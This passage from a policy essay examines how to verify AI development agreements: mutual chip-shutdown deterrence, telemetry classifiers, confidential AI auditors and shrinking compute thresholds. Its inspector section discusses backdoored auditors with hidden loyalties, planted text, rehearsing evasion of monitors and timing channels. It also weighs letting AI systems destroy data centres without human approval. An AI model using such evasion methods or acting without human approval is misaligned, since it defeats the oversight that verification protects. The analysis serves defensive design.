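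Each side would also build its new data centres near its rival, as a backup that is harder to hack. The United States might build in Mongolia, and China in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could seize the other's buildings. Kokotajlo expects the staff would destroy the chips to keep them out of enemy hands, which would have the same result. He thinks this is less likely to start a world war than Chinese missile strikes on data centres outside Washington.

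Only the data centres built under the deal would be at risk. Plan A slows work on algorithms but lets the world's stock of chips grow, so a breakdown of the deal becomes more dangerous every year. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* cites *AI Futures Project* figures in which the stock grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. Progress that would have taken a year in 2030 might take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Destroying the new chips would return both sides to roughly the computing power they had before the deal.

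The arrangement is meant to deter cheating because a government that is frightened enough by a rival's project can always stop it, though doing so would also harm itself. Kokotajlo wants that harm to be severe so that nobody uses the power over a lesser dispute. His example is a Chinese company that finds a way for AI models to keep learning on the job, which would break many existing safety methods. The United States might respond with tariffs or other ordinary pressure, and would halt the chips only if it feared something worse than losing its own.

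The plan also needs host countries. thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes a reader who can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially because the Americans could easily attack them there. thezvi thinks the economic benefits could overcome this opposition. Kokotajlo would choose another country if Canada refused, and adds that hosts would gain a say over AI because they could destroy the data centres. That would help to recruit hosts, but it would also give more governments the power to shut the data centres down.

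### A hold over the rival's economy

Plan A forecasts that much of the economy would depend on these chips by the 2030s. In a comment on the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, its author objects that each government would be putting its economy at the mercy of its greatest rival. China might halt everyone's chips because its economy depended on them less than America's did, then use the advantage to dominate. An unstable American president might halt them for no good reason. A government that considered these possibilities might refuse to sign.

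The critic also sees no clear signal that would justify using the power. In the Cold War, radar could show whether missiles were on their way, but a warning about AI might come from a panel of experts who disagree about whether a training run is dangerous. If a government can't tell a sincere warning from an excuse, the arrangement is less stable than nuclear deterrence.

One of Plan A's authors replied that research transparency combined with this deterrent would still be a large improvement on the present, even if governments had to settle disputes case by case. He invited critics to propose a better decision procedure. Kokotajlo answered more directly in the interview that an attacker who halted the chips would lose its own too, so a threat to do it over a tariff would not be believable.

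That answer works best when both sides would lose about the same. Suppose that losing the new chips would cost the United States 10% of its national income and China 4%. In a trade dispute worth 1% to each, neither could credibly threaten to halt the chips. In a dispute worth 6%, only China could. Codes might make the problem worse than seizing buildings would, because a government could withhold them from a few thousand chips at a time. Its rival would then have to decide whether to retaliate fully over a small loss, and engineers would need to design the system so that nobody could withhold codes gradually.

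*Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises nearly the opposite worry, that neither side would use the deterrent. The fear of retaliation that stops a state from attacking in a nuclear standoff would here stop it from punishing a cheat. If the United States broke the deal, China could either halt the American chips and lose its own, or keep its own and join the race. Halting the chips would bring certain and immediate economic losses, and it might also weaken China relative to the United States. The older American chips outside the arrangement would outnumber the Chinese ones by about ten to one, compared with less than two to one under the deal in 2040.

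The destruction would have to extend to chip factories and robots, which could otherwise soon replace the lost data centres. A cheat could also copy its best models elsewhere before its rival acted, or disable the shutdown mechanism in advance. The post suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could wreck two economies before anyone checked it.

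Kokotajlo accepts that a government might call its rival's bluff. He argues that if the others did nothing, it would probably be because they had had several years to study the danger and judged it fairly low. He worries more that regulators will approve something that turns out to be dangerous. Both replies make sense, but they also show how hard it is to decide how much a government should lose by using the deterrent. A loss large enough to prevent blackmail may also keep a government from acting against a cheat, and any change that reduces the loss to make enforcement easier also makes blackmail easier.

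As economies came to rely more on AI, halting the chips would do more damage, so governments would need a worse violation to justify it. The arrangement would be harder still with three or more leading AI powers. For example, if Europe caught up and put some of its data centres within China's reach, the United States would have to trust China to stop a European violation.

*Plan A's problem with dry tinder* proposes a deal that would avoid much of this by banning new data centres and chip factories at first, while allowing algorithms to improve slowly. If that deal collapsed, the parties would have no huge new stock of chips to race with, and building one would take time. Kokotajlo said he would be very happy with this version, although he pointed out that algorithms can't be uninvented the way chips can be destroyed. States would still need to find and count the chips, but they would have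 much less reason to give a rival the means to switch them off.

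## Can AI systems serve as inspectors?

Even without shutdown codes, a monitoring agreement would produce more evidence than people could read, since a large fleet of chips can answer billions of requests a day. Some of that evidence would be too secret for a rival's staff to see. AI could help with both problems because it reads quickly and its operators can erase it afterwards, whereas a human inspector would remember the secrets.

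### Searching for leads

The simplest job is to search outside sources for undeclared chips and buildings. An AI system could compare satellite pictures of one site over several months, or use trade data and company records to trace who owns an importer, as Kondi did. The IAEA's news-ranking software already does something similar.

Software that searches for hidden AI clusters can be wrong often and still be useful. Suppose a country has 100,000 industrial buildings, and five of them hide clusters. Software that recognises 80% of the hidden clusters and wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings would list about 1,000 buildings, four of which would contain clusters. Being on the list would not justify an accusation, but analysts could study 1,000 buildings much more easily than 100,000. These accuracy rates are invented, and real ones would be hard to measure because there are few known secret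 data centres to test the software on.

### Sorting the monitoring data

Researchers have measured how well software performs on data from declared sites. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power draw, temperature and memory use. The readings contain no prompts, training data or weights. The researchers recorded them once a second during about 1,400 runs on nine chip models. Some runs were ordinary training or inference, some were unrelated work such as video rendering, and 421 were disguised training.

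Their classifier, a program that sorts runs into training and not training, was right 98.2% of the time. It missed about 1% of training runs and wrongly flagged about 3% of other runs. It works partly because training needs roughly three times as much arithmetic as inference for the same amount of text. A cheater can spread the extra energy use over time but can't avoid it without training less.

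The classifier recognised at least 99.6% of disguised training that ran across several chips, even when the kind of disguise was new to it. But it recognised only 43 to 87% of new disguises designed by people who had studied an earlier version of it. Rahman and Tajdari treat such access as a disaster scenario, in which a developer has stolen the regulator's software. Under a treaty it could be normal, since a government would probably insist on examining any software used to check its compliance. The tests also used at most eight chips at a time, and they assume that the chips' reports are accurate, which would require tamper-resistant hardware.

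Another experiment suggests that a classifier can detect training without earlier data from a rival's models. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* describes a classifier that learned only from the power use of Llama models in training. It could distinguish training runs of Qwen, a different model family, from inference.

Even a 3% error rate would produce many false alarms in a large data centre. If 1,000 of 100,000 chips were used for secret training, the classifier would flag about 990 of them, along with about 3,000 chips doing permitted work. Inspectors who recomputed work from the flagged chips would find a violation in about one check out of four, compared with one in a hundred if they chose chips at random. They would still need some random checks, in case a cheat had learned to fool the classifier.

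Language models can do similar work and give reasons. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a demonstration in which a version of Claude read a chip's power, temperature and memory records. It judged whether the chip was training and how large the model on the chip was, and cited the signals behind its conclusions.

None of these tools can distinguish permitted training from forbidden training. Someone has to read the code, the logs or the data to do that, and these are what a laboratory most wants to keep secret.

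### Reading a secret without passing it on

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) discuss this problem in general terms in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. An arrangement has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces agreed rules about who may learn what, when, and how they may use it. One of their examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a bag is safe without revealing its contents.

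Once human inspectors have a copy of some information, its owner can't control how they use it. They also often have to see many irrelevant facts to confirm a relevant one, just as checking someone's age on a driving licence reveals other personal details. A neutral third party can stand between the two sides, but then somebody has to watch the third party, a problem Iraq had with the UN inspectors.

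Trask and colleagues divide the task into five parts:

- **Input privacy:** whoever processes the material can't read it.
- **Output privacy:** whoever receives the answer can't work backwards to the material.
- **Input verification:** the recipient can confirm that the material is genuine.
- **Output verification:** the recipient can confirm that the computer did the agreed work.
- **Flow governance:** the parties have settled who may change the arrangement.

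They warn that these tools are morally neutral. A government could use the same methods to enforce a harmful flow of information very precisely.

An AI model could take the place of the neutral third party, according to Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*. In one of their examples, a regulator asks whether a company stores customers' data unsafely. The model reads the company's code and may answer only "yes" or "no". Between rival states, such an audit might go as follows:

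1. The two sides agree on a model, a question and a list of permitted answers. Each side examines its own copy of the model.
2. They load the model into a sealed environment, such as the guarded room in Cankaya's design, and check that its fingerprint matches the copies they examined.
3. The prover supplies the secret material, and computers check it against commitments from the time of the training run.
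4. The model reads the material and answers. A simple filter blocks anything that isn't on the list.
5. Both sides receive the answer at a time fixed in advance, so that a delay can't carry a hidden message.
6. The operators erase the memory and cut the power.

Shumailov and colleagues set three conditions. The model must keep no information from one audit to the next. Information must enter and leave only by fixed routes that both sides can check. The model must also be trustworthy and good enough at the task. In 2025, they judged that existing technology only partly met these conditions.

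### What the prototypes can do

Antony Rowstron, a computer scientist at the British research agency ARIA, built an auditor of this kind. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), he had it examine the code behind 21 published computer science papers. The auditor could answer each question only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", and a second AI system combined the answers into a verdict. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes.

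As a control, Rowstron repeated the test with a randomly chosen wrong paper for each set of code. In all 21 cases, the system correctly found that the code did not implement the paper. It was less consistent on matters of degree. Three questions concerned only the code, such as whether it seemed complete, so changing the paper should not have affected the answers, but 18 of the 63 changed. Rowstron simulated the sealed environment and used a Google model that ran outside it, so the test measured only how well the AI read.

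Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, ran small models inside real secure enclaves and tried to make them reveal protected details. Without extra defences, questions designed to extract the details succeeded between 49% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the task. After the researchers trained the models to resist and had a second model screen every answer, the success rate fell to 4% or less. The true rate may be higher, because they counted only details that an automatic detector had marked as sensitive.

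A 4% leak could be far too much for a state secret. But these models wrote their answers in free text, and a one-word answer can reveal much less. The enclaves also require both sides to trust Intel and Nvidia.

### Did the run use a banned method?

Suppose an agreement bans models that reason in "neuralese", meaning internal numbers that people can't read, instead of in written steps. Cankaya lists such a rule among those states might want to verify. A laboratory has finished a training run, and a rival government wants to know whether the laboratory broke the rule.

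During the training run, the laboratory made commitments to its code, settings and logs. Inspectors first recompute a few randomly chosen stretches of the training to confirm that this code produced the model. Without this check, the auditor might read a compliant program that never ran. The two sides then ask the auditor whether the code ever feeds the model's internal numbers back in as its next input, in place of text. The auditor may answer only "yes", "no" or "unsure".

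The question must be worded carefully because ordinary language models also store internal numbers as they write, so a vaguer question about "hidden reasoning" might produce a "yes" for every run. If the answer is "no", the audit ends. If it is "yes" or "unsure", the parties ask narrower questions, such as one about a single file, before anyone makes an accusation.

The prover can calculate the most that the answers could reveal. With *K* questions and *A* permitted answers to each, the limit is

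*K × log₂ A* bits.

Rowstron allows about 40 questions with four possible answers each, so the answers can reveal at most about 80 bits. If the rivals asked ten questions with three possible answers each about each of 20 training runs, the limit would be about 317 bits, or 40 bytes, which is far too little to copy a model or its code.

The number of bits revealed doesn't measure how valuable a secret is, though. A single "yes" could reveal to a rival that a leading laboratory has tried a certain technique, which might save the rival years of research. The prover therefore needs a veto over each question as well as a limit on how many can be asked.

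### How the answer compares with a proof

A zero-knowledge proof would give a much stronger guarantee than an AI auditor, but about a narrower claim. If the mathematics behind the proof holds, a dishonest prover has almost no chance of getting a false statement accepted. An AI auditor offers no such bound, because tests can show how often it was wrong on past cases but not how often it will be wrong on cases that a government's experts designed to fool it.

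Shumailov and colleagues think better research could narrow this gap but not close it. Human language is imprecise, so nobody can turn a question like "does this code use a banned method?" into an exact mathematical function. The parties therefore can't use a zero-knowledge proof to answer the question unless they first replace it with a more exact one.

Ordinary code should answer any part of a question that is exact. In an early test, Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model now long outdated, to check solutions to a colouring puzzle. It was right only 35% of the time, but it wrote a correct program for checking them more often than that. Similarly, an AI auditor that has to check a million log entries against a compute limit should write a program that both sides can read, and use its own judgement only for questions that no program can settle.

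### Proving that the monitor's code is correct

The filter that blocks unauthorised answers is a good candidate for a mathematical proof because it is small and its task can be specified exactly. Engineers write a specification, such as "for every possible input, the output is yes, no or unsure". An AI model then writes a proof that the code meets the specification, and a small program called a proof checker tests every step. Each government can run its own checker without having to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

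Writing the proofs by hand takes too much labour for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. An AI model that could write most of the proof would make the method much more practical for a monitor's code.

Such a proof may cover less than the word "proof" suggests. For example, it might show only that no input up to a certain size can make a program crash from a memory error. Larger inputs could still crash it, and its answers could still be wrong.

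Likewise, a proof that the filter lets through only three words doesn't show that it passes on the word the model chose, or that the timing carries no message, unless the engineers included these points in the specification. The proof also applies only if the chip works as designed and the technicians installed the program that was proved. The AI auditor behind the filter would still have no such proof, because nobody knows how to write an exact specification of good judgement.

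### Why should a rival trust the inspector?

Examining a model can't yet rule out a hidden loyalty. A developer could train a model to inspect honestly until it finds a certain signal in the material, and then to answer in the developer's favour. Researchers call this a backdoor, and *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* lists detecting backdoors as an open problem.

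The two sides could train an inspector together, but they might argue about the training data. Each would have reason to suspect the other of secretly adding examples that plant a backdoor, and would want to test both the data and the finished model.

Both sides will want to examine the inspector model, but Shumailov and colleagues point out that anyone with a copy can also practise fooling it. A government could test thousands of ways to disguise a violation on its own copy before the audit. The parties could make this harder by examining several models and choosing one by lot on the day of the audit.

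The prover might also plant text in its files to mislead the auditor. Rowstron accepts that no filter can reliably prevent this, and relies instead on a signed record of everything the auditor read. A company that could end up in court may hold back for fear of leaving evidence, but a government would hold the readable record itself and could refuse to open it.

The inspector's written explanations may not settle the matter either. They are good evidence only if they reflect how the model reached its verdict, and a model with a hidden loyalty could give a plausible but false one.

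Several inspectors would be safer than one, provided that their mistakes are independent. If each of three inspectors misses a violation 10% of the time, all three will miss it only 0.1% of the time. They will disagree on 27% of violations, which would give the parties a reason to look again. But if the inspectors share a flaw, perhaps because they learned from similar data, all three could miss the same violations, as often as 10% of the time. Running one model on three separate computers, as the sealed room might, can expose a tampered computer but not a flaw in the model.

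### Which mistakes can others catch?

An unreliable AI does little harm when it searches satellite images, since an analyst can look at the same images. Inspectors can test a classifier's flags by recomputing the flagged work, and a proof checker will reject a faulty proof whoever wrote it. In these jobs, AI mostly decides where people and simpler machines should look. AI can still miss things, so random checks have to continue.

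Errors are much harder to correct in a confidential audit, because its purpose is to keep others from seeing the evidence. The prover can correct a false "yes" only by revealing more to clear itself. An inspector secretly loyal to the verifier could therefore raise false alarms to extract secrets. A false "no" is worse for the verifier, since nobody has a reason to look again.

The parties could measure an AI inspector's error rate by mixing known violations into its audits. If the inspector caught all of 300 planted cases, the parties could be 95% confident that it would miss no more than about 1% of similar ones. They would learn little about how well it detects violations disguised in a new way, and an inspector with a backdoor would pass the test easily.

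Newer software can search old records, so a party that cheats could be caught by later inspectors, though this helps only if the violation still matters by then. Until AI auditors have a longer track record against skilled opponents, it seems wise to treat their finding of no violation as one piece of evidence, alongside compute accounts and interviews with staff.

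## Would monitoring stay narrow as AI training gets cheaper?

Inspectors can hope to watch AI training without watching everyone who owns a computer because training takes so many specialised chips. But researchers keep finding better model designs, cleaner data and more efficient training methods, and anyone who learns them can train an equally capable model with fewer operations, and so with fewer chips.

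Negotiators therefore have to choose between fixing the compute limit and fixing the level of capability that nobody may reach in secret. If they fix the limit, say at 10^26 operations, the models people can train below it will get more capable every year. If they fix the capability, the limit has to fall and inspectors have to check smaller and smaller clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that monitoring must either expand over time or cover a lot of compute from the start.

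### From 29,000 chips to four

At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, about 29,000 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in 100 days. Let *r* be the factor by which better algorithms cut the operations needed each year. After *t* years, the same ability takes

*29,000 / rᵗ* chips.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts *r* at about 6. At that rate, the same ability would take about 134 chips after three years and about four after five. The 134 chips would cost about $5.4 million at today's price of $40,000 each and draw roughly as much power as 190 American homes. Thousands of companies and universities could afford them, and a satellite search for hidden clusters would be unlikely to find them.

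An older estimate puts *r* at 3, which would reduce the number of chips to about 1,070 after three years and 119 after five. The chips are also getting cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year as the year before, or 3.7 times as much after five years.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make the same argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Cankaya works. They warn that if efficiency keeps improving threefold a year, ordinary consumer computers will eventually become dangerous. They doubt anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

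### Do the gains reach small clusters?

The sixfold figure is much less certain than it looks. Ho and colleagues combined the results of 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) to place 179 models on one scale of ability. They then used three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, to see how much extra compute improves ability when the algorithms stay the same. They credited the rest of the improvement in leading models to better algorithms.

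In their equation, ability equals *k* log *F* + *b*, where *F* is the number of training operations and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. They found an average *k* of 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given ability therefore falls each year by a factor of *e* to the power 0.297/0.168, or about 6. But the Llama 2 models alone give a factor of 4, and the Llama 3.1 models give 20. The full range is 1 to 50. A factor of 1 would leave the requirement at 29,000 chips indefinitely, while a factor of 50 would reduce it to a single chip within three years.

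The equation also assumes that algorithms help small training runs as much as large ones. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test this, and many improvements work better at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example in which a design called mixture of experts makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient, but a run of 10^20 operations only 1.1 times as efficient.

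This could slow the shrinkage considerably. Suppose the computation needed falls sixfold a year until the run takes 10^25 operations, then twofold a year. After five years, the same ability would take about 220 chips instead of four. Inspectors would still have to inspect much smaller clusters than at first, but would have no reason to inspect laptops.

Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, which learn partly from the output of a stronger model. A small laboratory that can query a strong model may need less compute than their trend implies. An agreement that keeps strong models in public use would leave them available for distillation.

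Recent figures from Anthropic suggest that 10^26 operations is already a poor threshold. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by the company's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), reports that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that these included models that had advanced the frontier, and that a rule based only on 10^26 could miss some highly capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulators of large developers use 10^25 instead, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). About 2,900 H100s could complete a 10^25 run in 100 days.

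In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), one reader called this "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that depend on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. Nesov guessed that one of them, Claude Fable 5.0, took 3 × 10^26 operations, and that newer methods would reduce this to about 10^26. How bad the news is depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need, which nobody knows.

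Progress may also speed up as AI takes over more of the research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that by October 2026 research at Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as before, probably because of AI, with a range from 30% faster to three times as fast (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*). If efficiency gains also came twice as fast, a sixfold yearly saving would become 36-fold, and the number of chips needed would fall from 29,000 to about 22 in two years.

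### Phones, laptops and scattered chips

Shrinking training requirements would matter most if people could train dangerous models on devices they already own. That is impractical today because small chips have too little memory and exchange data too slowly, so a hundred of them do much less useful work than their combined speed suggests. Even the largest decentralised training run, at about 0.1% of frontier scale, used dedicated AI chips in different locations.

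If training becomes six times more efficient every year, a decentralised run a thousand times smaller than today's largest could produce a model as able as today's best in just under four years. At a threefold yearly gain, it would take a little over six. Developers would still have to make the newer methods work over slow connections, but they might also get better at decentralised training itself.

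The share of the world's phones and computers needed for secret training would shrink in the same way. Plan A estimates it at 5 to 10%, and Astral Codex Ten argues that not even the Chinese government could secretly enlist that many. If the computing needed fell sixfold each year, one device in every 2,000 to 4,000 would be enough after three years. That is a few million devices, and criminals have secretly taken over networks of that size before.

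Plan A prepares for a growing stock of consumer hardware. If production looked likely to reach about twice today's level, which would happen in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, governments might introduce cap-and-trade, limiting total production and letting manufacturers trade shares of it. They might also require chips that can't train AI.

However, if training algorithms became twice as efficient, the existing devices could do as much training as twice as many devices can now. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, it doubles in less than five months. So the mid-2030s date means little unless the agreement also slows research on algorithms, which is one of Plan A's aims.

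### How far two proposals already reach

Scher and colleagues would start with wide coverage. Their draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The lower limit would not affect most people, but the upper one is strict enough that it would have banned DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that used about 4 × 10^24 operations.

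The draft would require anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to keep them in a monitored facility. A cluster of exactly 16 would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so the rule leaves a comfortable margin at first. But if the computation needed to reach a given ability fell threefold each year, then after two years the same 16 chips could match today's 10^24 run in about 200 days. To prevent this, the draft also restricts research.

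Under Plan A, inspectors would at first concentrate on AI chips and data centres, and governments would add measures for consumer hardware only if they became necessary. Alexander expects that nobody would need a licence for a laptop, and that manufacturers would probably redesign their chips before any tax or cap had been in place for long.

Plan A would also ban training new open-weight models after 2030. Developers can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded or add safeguards to them. Alexander thinks the ban may make little practical difference, because companies that spend $10 billion on a model are unlikely to give it away. Existing models would remain legal, and nobody would search private computers for them.

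Plan A would make companies publish their algorithms instead of their model weights, so that any company with enough compute could build a comparable model. It forecasts that in 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, will each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute.

Neither the ban nor redesigned phones would require inspectors to watch the public. Officials could check phone chips at the factory, as they would AI chips. But both would be new legal limits on what people may make, so governments would be doing much more than observing one activity. The 16-chip rule would expand monitoring by bringing many university departments and small companies under inspection.

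### Watching researchers instead of computers

If nobody found algorithms that train AI with less computing power, inspectors could keep watching only large clusters indefinitely. Scher and colleagues would therefore prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or could help people evade the agreement's checks. They would still allow specialised AI, such as software for self-driving cars.

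Their reasons also include sudden advances. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the operations needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. A similar discovery could make smaller, unmonitored clusters sufficient for advanced training before inspectors had time to adjust. Someone might also find an entirely different approach to AI that needs little compute.

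They think the restriction is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Governments would interview them, encourage whistleblowers and use their intelligence agencies. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

Ideas would be harder to inspect than chips, because a researcher can work out an idea on paper, and a government can't easily prove that none of its scientists have done so. Large experiments still need chips, which gives inspectors some physical evidence, and improvements that appear only at large scale are hard to discover without such experiments. The restriction would probably slow the search for better algorithms without stopping it. It would also require inspectors to watch people, as the American consultants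 expected nuclear inspectors to do in 1946.

Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach by requiring that algorithms be published. When the AI Futures Project released the plan, one critic argued in the discussion that researchers would probably find and publish an algorithm efficient enough for modest hardware. The critic wanted to restrict AI knowledge to people with security clearances and to keep Chinese officials constantly present in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones.

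A Plan A co-author replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety claims, and that restricting speech is generally harmful. He was open to stricter rules if governments had the will and could limit the damage. Another participant argued that if both governments knew a secret algorithm that needed very little compute, either could run it without the other finding out. Secrecy would keep the algorithm from terrorists and small companies, but the two governments that signed the deal could no longer check each other's compliance.

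The critic answered that secrecy would gain time, though the situation would remain very dangerous. That seems right, because a secret project could use everyone's published improvements but would have to find or steal unpublished ones. However, neither publication nor secrecy would let inspectors verify a limit on an algorithm that runs on a few machines.

### Measuring the model instead of the chips

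Another possibility is to limit what a model can do, however few chips it took to train. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, suggested that developers compare models by their perplexity after pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

At each point in the text, the model gives a probability, *p*, to the word or word fragment that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so better models have lower perplexity. A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

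Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

A loss limit would automatically take account of better algorithms, whereas a count of chips would not by itself reveal how much more each operation was achieving. This matters because the rate of improvement can change sharply. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. These are equivalent to falls in perplexity of about 2% and 14% a year.

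Reinforcement learning after pretraining can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. If governments limited only pretraining loss, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning.

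In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They add that a company could make a strong model look weak. For example, a model that gave the letter Z no probability would have infinite perplexity but could still write brilliant code. That trick would be obvious, but a company might use subtler ones, such as changing how the software divides text into fragments or training on data that worsens the loss in a way that is hard to reverse.

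Measuring the loss could be a narrow check. Two governments could run a committed model on agreed text in a sealed room and release one number, or only whether the model passed. Checking for tricks requires much more access. Larsen and colleagues say auditors would have to read the pretraining algorithms and datasets, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Network taps and sealed rooms are meant to keep those algorithms and datasets secret.

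Even a friendly evaluator has had trouble getting and publishing such information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. Kahn reports that METR was also not allowed to assess how Anthropic divided its computing between making AI more capable and making it safer.

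In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to go further by embedding outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. A company may accept this from evaluators it has chosen, but the US government would probably not allow Chinese inspectors the same access.

Public benchmarks reveal fewer secrets because anyone can test a released model. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. But it also reported a false acceleration in 38% of simulations, on average. A reported acceleration could prompt inspectors to look more closely, but it would be weak grounds for an accusation. The method also can't measure models that companies keep private.

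The same gap affects every limit on ability or loss. Inspectors can't test a model unless they know it exists, so they would still need to account for the chips. They could use a loss limit to identify which declared models had violated it, but they would have to keep extending their search for undeclared models to smaller clusters.

Larsen and colleagues still support a loss limit, as one rule among several. They worry that companies would keep discovering better methods during the slowdown and use them all at once when it ended, so they would also limit progress on pretraining algorithms. Dean and Larsen's proposal to cap the share of compute that goes to capability research would also slow progress on reinforcement learning and algorithms. The cap wouldn't require a definition of a dangerous model, but companies would have to log every workload for auditors.

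### How many years does a deal need?

Supporters of a slowdown can reply that monitoring only has to stay narrow until researchers know how to build advanced AI safely, or until governments are better prepared for it. Alexander adds that nobody expects Plan A to become law before the danger is much clearer, around 2028 or 2029 in the plan's scenario, and that some measures could wait until events showed whether they were needed.

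How long monitoring could stay narrow depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve. The table starts with an AI ability that takes 29,000 H100s 100 days to train, and shows when fewer chips would be enough. The slowest rate assumes that restrictions on research are effective, and the fastest assumes that AI doubles the pace of a sixfold trend.

| Yearly saving | Years until 1,000 H100s are enough | Years until 16 are enough |
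|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 8.3 | 18.5 |
| 3-fold | 3.1 | 6.8 |
| 6-fold | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| 36-fold | 0.9 | 2.1 |

If dangerous abilities take more compute to develop, monitoring can stay narrow for longer. Each extra factor of ten adds 1.3 years if better algorithms cut the compute required sixfold a year, and 5.7 years if they cut it 1.5-fold. An agreement to prevent something that takes 10^28 operations could therefore begin by monitoring only much larger clusters than the table assumes. The same reasoning favours starting early, before better algorithms have used up the margin.

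At recent rates of progress, inspectors who checked only clusters of 1,000 or more chips could maintain the starting standard for far less than the decade that Plan A needs. Even with a 1.5-fold saving, they would fall nearly two years short of that decade unless training became dangerous only well above 10^26 operations.

Plan A estimates that a secret project would have a thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. Such a project would also catch up with the companies' old models eventually. With free access to published algorithms, it would take about 1.9 years if the compute needed for training fell sixfold each year, and 8.4 years if it fell 1.5-fold. After Anthropic's disclosure, another commenter on backslashN's post concluded that covert projects would be easier than Plan A had assumed and that the pause therefore could not last as long.

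Scher and colleagues want an agreement that could last for decades, because they think the safety problem may be very hard. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but doubt it would be enough. Over decades, monitoring would reach very small computers unless the limits on research held for a generation. A five-year pause could avoid monitoring ordinary computers even at a threefold saving, if the parties were willing to inspect clusters of about 120 chips by the end.

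Negotiators could write that lower limit into the treaty from the start and require every party to ratify any reduction. Inspectors would then have no authority over smaller clusters, however much algorithms improved. But the agreement would stop preventing the dangerous ability once a smaller cluster could reach it, so the parties would need to have another way of preventing it by then.

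## Who could use the monitoring system to take or keep power?

An inspectorate that checks smaller and smaller clusters will eventually know where nearly all serious computing happens, and it may have equipment on the cables. If much of the economy runs on those machines by then, people seeking power will have reason to take control of the inspectorate, even if it has no authority to legislate or police.

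Someone who wanted power could use the system to read what people ask AI or to threaten to cut off their computing power. They could also control the inspectors, and a government could use the system against its own citizens. These four methods require different kinds of access, so a design that prevents one may still allow the others.

### Reading what people ask AI

A rival government would read AI traffic for military plans and trade secrets, while a government at home might care more about journalists and opposition candidates. Both need the plaintext (the readable version of the traffic), and monitoring designs differ mainly in who holds it.

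*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains that only the prover stores the plaintext in Cankaya's design, so a foreign government sees almost nothing. But a company has to obey the government of the country where it operates, which could order it to hand over everything it has stored. The design therefore doesn't protect users' secrets from their own government, even though it protects each state's secrets from the other state.

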